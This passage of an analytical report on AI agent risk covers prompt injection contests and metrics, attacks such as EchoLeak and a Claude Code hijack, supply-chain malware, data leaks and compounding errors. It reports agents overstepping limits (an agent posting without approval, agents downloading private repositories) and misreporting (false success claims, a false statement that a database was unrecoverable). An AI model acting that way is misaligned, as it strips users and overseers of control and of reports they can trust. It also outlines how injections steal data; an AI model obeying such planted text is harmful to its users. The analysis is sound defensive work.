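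The result of a fixed test also depends on where its attacks came from. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Claude models would comply with harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising the request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that a program revised after each refusal. Jailbreaks differ from injections because the user asks for the harm, but the result is another reason to distrust a low attack success rate on a fixed test. Baek and colleagues list inconsistent metrics and limited adaptive testing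 of defences among the main obstacles to comparing studies of agent security.

### The public contests of 2025 and 2026

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a bigger contest that Gray Swan had run in the spring of 2025. The contest included both indirect attacks and direct ones, in which participants tried to persuade an agent to break its rules.

| | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
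|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect, usually concealed |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The 2025 results also include much higher figures, measured as shares of user sessions: 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall. A session could presumably contain many attempts. Most of the gap between 27.1% and the later contest's 3.2% could come from different denominators, scenarios and success criteria, so it doesn't show that agents became eight times as safe within a year.

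The number of scenarios in which each model failed at least once is easier to interpret. In spring 2025, participants induced every targeted harmful behaviour in every model. In the later contest, participants made Gemini 2.5 Pro fail in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. This suggests progress by at least one developer, although Opus 4.5 faced 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 80,000 for each of the earlier models. Only 0.5% of the attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 35% of the scenarios.

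An average over attempts also understates how well the best attackers do. In the later contest, one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant contributed every version of it, and each of the next three most versatile templates also came from a single participant. Most of the other attempts came from people with less effective ideas, which lowers the average.

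According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held further rounds of the contest in 2026, most recently in August, and has added a three-week public bounty for injections against agents as companies ship them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, companies whose models were tested, helped write the analysis by Dziemian and colleagues.

### From one attempt to a determined attacker

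A success rate per attempt would describe an attacker who tries once and gives up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance over 100 attempts is still almost 10%.

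Real attempts are not independent, and measured success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares measured and predicted success for several Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Fable 5 figures from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Model and number of attempts | One attempt, measured | All attempts, if independent | All attempts, measured |
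|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5, 15 attempts | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks on a model never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed 2% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because more attempts don't help in half of the scenarios.

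Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than this. In the late 2025 contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could also switch to easier scenarios, as criminals can switch to easier targets.

The formula is also misleading when an attacker sends one text to many victims. At a 0.1% success rate, an email sent to 1,000 agents would have a 63% chance of compromising at least one if the agents failed independently. But if they all run the same model with the same settings, the email will tend to work on many of them or on none. The analysis of the spring 2025 contest warns of such correlated failures, because attacks often worked on several developers' models. The average loss might be the same, but the worst single attack would do far more damage.

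### The newest models

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, uses a fixed benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan built from its contests. Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

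These percentages for Fable 5.1 are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. An older model, Opus 4.8, partly answered nearly a quarter of the runs, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber and biology content redirect some requests to it. This had little effect on the result, since one of the five successes came from those runs. The remaining weakness is mostly in agents that operate a graphical interface, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

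A model's score can get worse without any change to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5, released in July, but the Fable 5.1 system card lists 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports, and began requiring outside testers to leave its content filters on. The new attacks are the likelier explanation for the increase. A fixed benchmark measures how well a model resists the attacks collected by a certain date.

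The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Both can be true, because a model that resists every attack in a test could still fail against a new one.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

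In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 indirect injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model. A successful injection would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results in August.

| Agent and setting | Success rate | Successes implied |
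|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The two Claude rows provide almost no evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted all but about two of the attacks without it. Far more attacks succeeded against Codex without its automatic reviewer, and the reviewer prevented about 70% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures mainly measure the underlying models, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

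The comparison between the companies also needs some care. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the models in the test. It isn't obvious which company this favours. In the spring 2025 contest, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so attacks developed on one Claude model should work well against others. But Anthropic had time to correct Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors, even though it never saw these scenarios.

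Zero successes in 720 runs against one model don't establish a success rate of zero. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent, and treating each scenario as one observation raises the limit to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Willison (2026) welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect an agent with project instructions to fetch a malicious software package, since fetching packages is a normal part of its work.

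### Why a success rate of 80% can also be right

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page, and each of three variants worked in three or four out of five runs. This doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which is the share of attacks in a prepared collection that worked. Rehberger instead measured how reliably an attack worked after he had designed it for this agent and setting, and his figures leave out any earlier ideas that failed.

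Five runs per variant also leave a wide margin of error, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Even a rate of about 15% would be a serious weakness, because an attacker who has found a working method has no reason to use any other. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

The attack may not have been prompt injection. Willison accepted a reader's correction that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that it would run hostile code by taking steps that seemed reasonable. The scenarios Trajectory Labs used contained planted instructions, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of resistance to an attack without any. A filter that scans incoming text for suspicious commands would also miss such an attack.

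According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic's claim is much more modest than a headline rate of zero suggests. If a company compares injection and accidents by expected loss, which of the two results it uses can change which risk ranks higher.

An open challenge gave a more reassuring result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an agent running Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The agent had explicit rules against revealing credentials or following commands in emails, so the challenge tested a careful configuration as well as the model. Willison still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated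 attacker might succeed where those 6,000 attempts failed.

### Injection on the open web

Red-team tests estimate how often an attack works, but not how often an agent encounters one. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, mostly in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles about them. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two databases of internet-connected machines brought the total to roughly 15,400 injections.

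Most of these injections served purposes other than theft. Website operators had placed 81% of the injections in the main crawl on their own sites. Across all the sources, about 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation, for example by telling a model to treat the page as the authority on its subject. The most common template was only a request for random numbers. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

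Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the structure showed that the instruction was in a comment or a hidden field.

This survey comes closest to measuring how often agent sessions encounter attacks. An agent that read 20 random pages per session would encounter an injection in about one session in 6,200, and it would usually be harmless. But agents don't visit pages at random, and the survey doesn't cover email, private documents or code. It also relied on matching known phrases, so it would miss injections written to avoid them.

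*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). That month, The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows users' discussions, described a well-known website that served an injection to Claude Code, which recognised and refused it.

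In October, another security company, Sublime Security, saw prompt injections added to an ordinary invoice fraud. The emails asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000 and contained invisible instructions for any agent that read them (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The fraud could work on a person or an agent, so adding the hidden text took the criminals little extra effort. If this becomes common, attacks could reach many more agents without more criminals.

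### Why known losses are few

Researchers often demonstrate attacks on AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In the count by Wang, Alam and colleagues, prompt injection accounted for most of the demonstrations on shipped products but only two of the incidents that did harm. The gap could mean that models resist most attacks, that few people attack, that victims don't notice the attacks, or that they don't tell anyone.

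Strong models can't fully explain why losses from injection are rare. Losses were already rare in the spring of 2025, when participants in Gray Swan's contest could make every model misbehave in every way they tried. Many companies also use models much weaker than the best ones. Resistance probably matters more now that some models withstand nearly every known attack.

A shortage of attackers fits the evidence better. Website owners with fairly harmless aims wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and criminals had cheaper, familiar methods. Fewer agents had access to money or production systems in 2025, so there was less to steal. If this explanation is right, the low number of losses could rise quickly, and the reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that criminals are becoming more interested.

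Poor detection could explain why few thefts by prompt injection are reported. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it, and participants managed this thousands of times. A victim whose agent leaked a password might discover the misuse weeks later and blame phishing. Poor detection is a weaker explanation for the shortage of reported destructive attacks, because an injected command that wiped a database would be as obvious as an accidental one. The public record contains dozens of accidental deletions, so destructive injections are probably rare, perhaps partly because criminals have little to gain from them.

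Some prompt injections surely go unreported, since a company that has lost data to a criminal may prefer to stay silent. That alone is unlikely to explain why Wang, Alam and colleagues counted so many more accidents than injections, but data theft that nobody noticed could explain more of the gap.

Developers could better estimate how often agents meet prompt injection attacks in real work. Anthropic runs probes across many of its products that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The share of checked sessions in which a probe correctly flagged an attack would provide such an estimate. It would leave out attacks the probes miss, but unlike the incident databases, it wouldn't depend on victims noticing and reporting them.

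## Data exfiltration as an outcome with several causes

Data exfiltration is an outcome and prompt injection is one of its causes, so a list that ranks both can count the same loss twice. Each month, the invented company loses $250,000 to five successful injections and $100,000 to accidents caused by its agents. Suppose all five injections steal data, and $5,000 of the accident losses come from files that an agent sent to the wrong person. A report that listed injection ($250,000), exfiltration ($255,000) and accidents ($100,000) separately would add up to $605,000, although the company lost $350,000. Exfiltration would rank first only because it includes the losses from every injection.

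The label "data exfiltration" is useful for deciding what to protect, because customers whose records leak may care little how it happened. Preventing the next leak requires knowing which of at least four causes was responsible. An attacker's injected instruction can make the agent send data out. A hostile or compromised component, such as a software package or an email tool, can take the data. The agent can misjudge what it may share with whom. Or someone can misconfigure a system around the agent, such as the database that stores its conversations.

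### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) shows how a single email tool can supply all three capabilities in the trifecta. In its example, a stranger emails someone's AI assistant, claiming that its owner wants password-reset emails forwarded to a new address and then deleted. The inbox holds the private data, the stranger's message is the untrusted content, and forwarding sends the data out.

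GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had the same combination. An agent using it could read issues that anyone may file on a public project, open private repositories, and create pull requests that revealed what it had found there. It is hard to list every way data can leave a system, since any web request, image download or clicked link can carry data in its address.

By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 successful attacks of this kind on real products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. That protects the product as shipped, but the model is still just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and a user who connects another tool may open a new route.

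The trifecta describes the capabilities an injection needs to steal data, not how likely the injection is to succeed. The other causes of exfiltration don't require all three.

| Cause | Private data | Hostile text that the agent reads | Way out that the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Compromised component | Needed, but the component can read it directly | Not needed | Not needed, if the component sends the data itself |
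| Agent's misjudged sharing | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Misconfiguration around the agent | Needed, but only in storage | Not needed | Not needed |

Keeping all untrusted content away from an agent therefore addresses only one of the four causes. Such an agent would pass Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline based on the trifecta, but could still post a confidential script on a public page, as one did at Anthropic.

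### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published the details on 11 June.

The attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions for Copilot to collect private data and put it into a web address that led to the attacker's server. Copilot read these instructions when it later retrieved the email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes this as an extended version of an attack he had seen in a dozen other products. In the basic version, the data escapes when the user clicks a link. EchoLeak needed no click, though Kumar and colleagues point out that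 the victim did have to ask Copilot something. It also got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that removed links (Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*).

An attacker using EchoLeak could have taken anything in Copilot's context, the text it was working with at the time. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said no bad actor had used it to reach sensitive user data. Microsoft is best able to check this, but it also has the most reason to want to find no misuse. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their title, which is accurate in that it affected a real product, but there are no known victims.

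Stricter limits on which addresses Copilot's answers could contact would have stopped the theft even after the model obeyed the email. Excluding email from outside the company from Copilot's searches would also have stopped it, but an assistant that can't search customers' emails is much less useful.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many providers, and dozens of agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran them.

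The attackers, known as TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws in their software. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. In February an intruder stole credentials from Trivy's automated build system. The maintainers revoked the ones they knew about but missed others, and on 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to plant malicious code in Trivy. The code searched the build systems of Trivy's users for secrets. LiteLLM's build system held a token for publishing to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the attackers apparently used it to upload their own releases. CloudSEK doesn't treat this last step as certain because the records that would link a particular theft to a particular upload aren't public.

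Once it ran, the malware gathered cloud keys, database passwords and API keys for AI models, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python executes every time it starts, so the theft could happen even if no program used LiteLLM. The research company FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until a machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces the infection to an MCP plugin in the coding tool Cursor. The plugin had downloaded LiteLLM automatically.

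In the LiteLLM case, an agent's plugin brought the malware onto the machine, but no model had to read or obey a planted instruction. Help Net Security nevertheless uses the case to open an article about prompt injection as the main cause of agent failures, so readers could easily mistake it for a prompt injection attack.

Published figures for the malware's reach conflict. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's version fits the other evidence better. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which comes to only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes but about 258,000 in PyPI's longer period. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of the larger total, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch whatever version is newest.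 There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

The largest totals describe the whole campaign, which began five days before the LiteLLM releases. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, analysed data obtained by CloudSEK and found AWS keys from 320 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157. A slightly different count from the same data gives 434,000 captured files and more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) explains that this is not a count of victims, and Kurmi's total of 2,186 isn't one either. An organisation's presence in the data doesn't show that anyone used its credentials.

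Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, confirmed an intrusion and traced it to the malicious LiteLLM versions. Attackers got in through Trivy in two other confirmed cases. In one, they entered the code repositories of Checkmarx, a security company, and in the other they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

It is hard to tell how much data Mercor lost. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor (2026) reports that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it has no evidence of fraud. Both accounts could be true, because source code and videos take up a lot of space without identifying many people. But Mercor's statement gives no figure that an outsider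 could check.

Simple precautions would have kept users from installing the malicious releases. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the software) were safe because the image specifies exact versions of everything it installs. PyPI also recommends refusing any release less than, say, three days old. That delay would have been ample here, but urgent security fixes need an exception to it.

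### An email tool with one extra line

In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a tool that lets agents send email, was copying every message to its developer's server. The developer had taken code from a legitimate project by the email service Postmark and published it under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the sixteenth added one line that blind-copied each email to an outside address.

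An agent could use the tool correctly and still leak every message it sent. When the agent asked it to send an email, the tool added an extra recipient and reported success. That recipient never appeared in anything the model read, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak.

Koi guesses that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the tool, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth led to active use. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, so 1,500 a week can't have lasted long. Automated copying and repeat installations could account for many of those downloads. The tool leaked real emails from anyone who used it, possibly including password resets and invoices, but Koi names no victim.

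A company could have avoided the problem by installing Postmark's official version, or by staying on an earlier version until someone had reviewed the new one. It could also have spotted the unfamiliar address in its outgoing mail logs, but only after the first messages had gone out.

### Bad advice at Meta

Leaks without an attacker are often less clear-cut than headlines suggest. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply without approval, as The Information first reported. An employee followed its incorrect advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

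The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its internal incident scale, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, but insisted that "no user data was mishandled". The company may mean that nobody misused the data they could see. Data still reached people not entitled to it, so the event counts as exfiltration in the broad sense, though the reports describe no access by outsiders. It is unclear whether anyone was harmed.

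In the leak at Meta reported by Knowles (2026), the agent exceeded its scope by posting, and its advice was faulty, but a person made the change that exposed the data. The headline, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, therefore gives the agent too much of the blame. Kumar and colleagues put cases in which a human acted on an AI system's output in a separate category. These cases account for 36 of their 487 records, and 31 of the 36 involved realised harm, so they deserve attention even though the agent didn't take the final step.

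An approval step before the agent posted would have prevented its unauthorised reply. But the employee could have received the same bad advice by asking the agent directly, so requiring a second person to review any change to data access would have been better protection. That review would also catch an engineer who made the same mistake without AI.

In other cases the agent moved the data itself. Halamish and Tokarev mention an agent built with OpenClaw that leaked passwords after its owner let it work autonomously. They also cite a complaint that Claude Code had displayed secret keys in a developer's terminal, which may not be exfiltration if only the developer saw them. The most serious case with no outside attacker is the intrusion into Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents downloaded private repositories. The term "misjudged sharing" understates what they did.

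### The Sears database

The biggest exposure by number of records had very little to do with an agent's decisions. Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company, uses an AI assistant called Samantha to chat with customers and take their calls. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases of Samantha's conversations on the open internet, with no password or encryption.

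*Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) describes publicly accessible databases that held about 2.1 million chat transcripts, 1.4 million call recordings with their transcripts, and 207,000 scheduling logs. These records contained customers' names, home addresses, email addresses and details of repair appointments. Fowler reported the databases to the parent company, Transformco, which blocked public access the next day.

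These are counts of files, so the number of customers could be quite different. One customer may have produced several files, and a single spreadsheet contained 54,359 complete chats. Fowler doesn't know who managed the databases, how long they had been open or whether anyone else had found them. The exposure is certain, but nobody has documented fraud or any other loss to a customer because of it.

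Halamish and Tokarev wrongly present the Sears case as damage by an agent, writing that the chatbot "exposed 3.7 million customer records." The chatbot took part in the conversations, but people left the databases open. Elsewhere in their report, Halamish and Tokarev attribute such exposures to misconfigured storage or access controls. Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, calls the case a basic security failure, and a password would have prevented the exposure.

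The same report attributes the March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code to an agent, but says the immediate cause was a debug file that pointed to an internal repository. A person can make that mistake just as easily, so the explanation doesn't establish that an agent was responsible.

The assistant made the Sears exposure worse in one respect, because it sometimes kept recording for up to four hours when callers failed to hang up, capturing conversations that had nothing to do with appliances. Ending calls automatically and deleting old recordings would have left much less to expose, even without a password.

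### Records against events

Counting records and counting events put different causes first.

| Cause | Events | Largest count of exposed items | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 17 cases on real products in Willison's list to June 2025 | None for EchoLeak | None documented for EchoLeak |
| Compromised component | Two described here, one of them part of a campaign that touched over 2,000 organisations | 78,330 secrets, across the whole campaign | Mercor, through LiteLLM; Checkmarx and the European Commission, through Trivy |
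| Agent's misjudged sharing | At most 21 in Halamish and Tokarev's collection | No reliable count | Unclear at Meta |
| Misconfiguration around the agent | One described here | About 3.77 million files at Sears | None documented at Sears |

The events column combines collections made for different purposes, so it can't be used to estimate how often each cause occurs. The figure of 21 is the 22 exposures of data and secrets that Halamish and Tokarev report, minus Sears. It is an upper limit, because others may also turn out to be ordinary misconfiguration. Even so, it is far below the 137 cases of real-world damage in the same collection, though leaks are easier to miss.

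Misconfiguration accounts for far more items than the other causes. Sears exposed about 48 files for every secret the TeamPCP campaign captured. But the number of items is a poor guide to the loss, because a chat about a broken washing machine and the key to a company's cloud account each count as one item, and the key may give access to a database with millions of records. A total that included Sears under "AI agents" would mostly measure one open database.

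In these cases, the evidence of harm is strongest for compromised components, and the harm may not be over. In July 2026, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials stolen in the TeamPCP campaign long after the theft, according to The Hacker News. A stolen key works until its owner replaces it, so an incident record closed in April could omit most of the eventual harm.

Limits on outgoing connections come closest to a shared defence. Kurmi, whose company sells them, argues that they would have stopped the secrets from leaving in every attack of the TeamPCP campaign. Tighter limits could also have blocked EchoLeak. They would not have stopped the other three cases, because the postmark-mcp copies went out through an email service the user had deliberately connected, Meta's data became visible to its own staff, and anyone with a browser could fetch the Sears files from outside.

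## Compounding errors in long tasks

A compounding error is harder to trace than a leak or a deletion, which investigators can usually trace to one action, because every step after the first may look reasonable. For example, an agent preparing a sales report might misread a column of dates. It might then total the wrong quarter, write an accurate summary of the wrong totals and update the company's forecast to match.

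### The step-probability model

The simplest model assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that any error spoils the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability

p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
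| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p, the success rate for the whole task falls to a chosen level s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate, although the improvement would barely show on a test of single steps.

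Real sessions are long enough for small error rates to matter. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 6,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, contains 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If agents got 99% of calls right, only 55% of sessions that long would be free of errors.

### Repairs, clusters and steps that can't be undone

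Agents often notice and fix their mistakes, which the compounding-error model does not account for. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they matter, its lasting error rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs.

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. Among episodes with a resolution visible in the log, the agent had corrected itself in only 3%. The figure was about 20% for malformed commands and wrong file paths, probably because the shell returns an error message immediately. The sample excludes mistakes that agents fixed before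 anyone objected, so neither figure is a true repair rate.

Errors also come in clusters. Suppose two agents each get 1% of their steps wrong in tasks of 100 steps. If the first agent's errors are independent, it completes 37% of its tasks without an error. The second agent's errors come in runs of ten, because one misreading spoils the next nine steps. It completes about 90% of its tasks without an error, but each failure leaves ten errors to find.

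Some tasks are harder than others for a given agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's data on agents that attempted the same task several times. In 83% of cases the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again is therefore less useful than it would be if attempts were independent.

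The formula also gives every step the same weight, even though nobody can reverse a few of them, such as sending a payment. An agent may repair most of its other errors, for example by rewriting a bad paragraph, but that high repair rate doesn't protect against mistakes at the irreversible steps.

### Whether the error rate changes during a task

METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

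The best model in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, close to the 15 minutes that METR measured, and 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute. Newer models can complete far longer tasks, but the ratios between the task lengths for different success rates would be the same for any agent with a constant failure rate.

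People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, possibly because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the prediction for six.)

After a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that the data can't establish this either. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% risk of failure per step on half of all tasks and a constant 10% risk on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-step tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 39% for 20-step tasks, but the agent completes 47%, because it still completes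 most of the easy ones. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although its risk never changes during a task.

In controlled experiments, models' error rates rose over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. Inserting wrong answers into a model's history caused it to make more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

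Zhao tested whether models make more errors on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic, and each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The simple model squares the short-task success rate and so predicts that 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first half right.

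The effect appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments, including one on a second model, and the longer input accounted for the largest share of it. Both models are small, and arithmetic chains are much tidier than office work. Still, a company that tests its agent on short tasks and extrapolates with p^n could easily overestimate its success on long ones.

### How a false report keeps an error alive

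An error lasts longer if the agent reports that the work succeeded. The model reads that report before its next step and may treat it as fact in later steps, and the user may skip a check. If the claim goes into a commit message or notes, another agent can rely on it days later. The Replit agent's false claim that nobody could restore the database might have made the database's owner give up on recoverable data.

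Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 22.6% of their episodes. Typically, the agent said that a feature, test or deployment worked and the developer immediately found that it didn't. Problems of all kinds also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. Unrepaired errors could explain this, but so could difficult projects or demanding developers.

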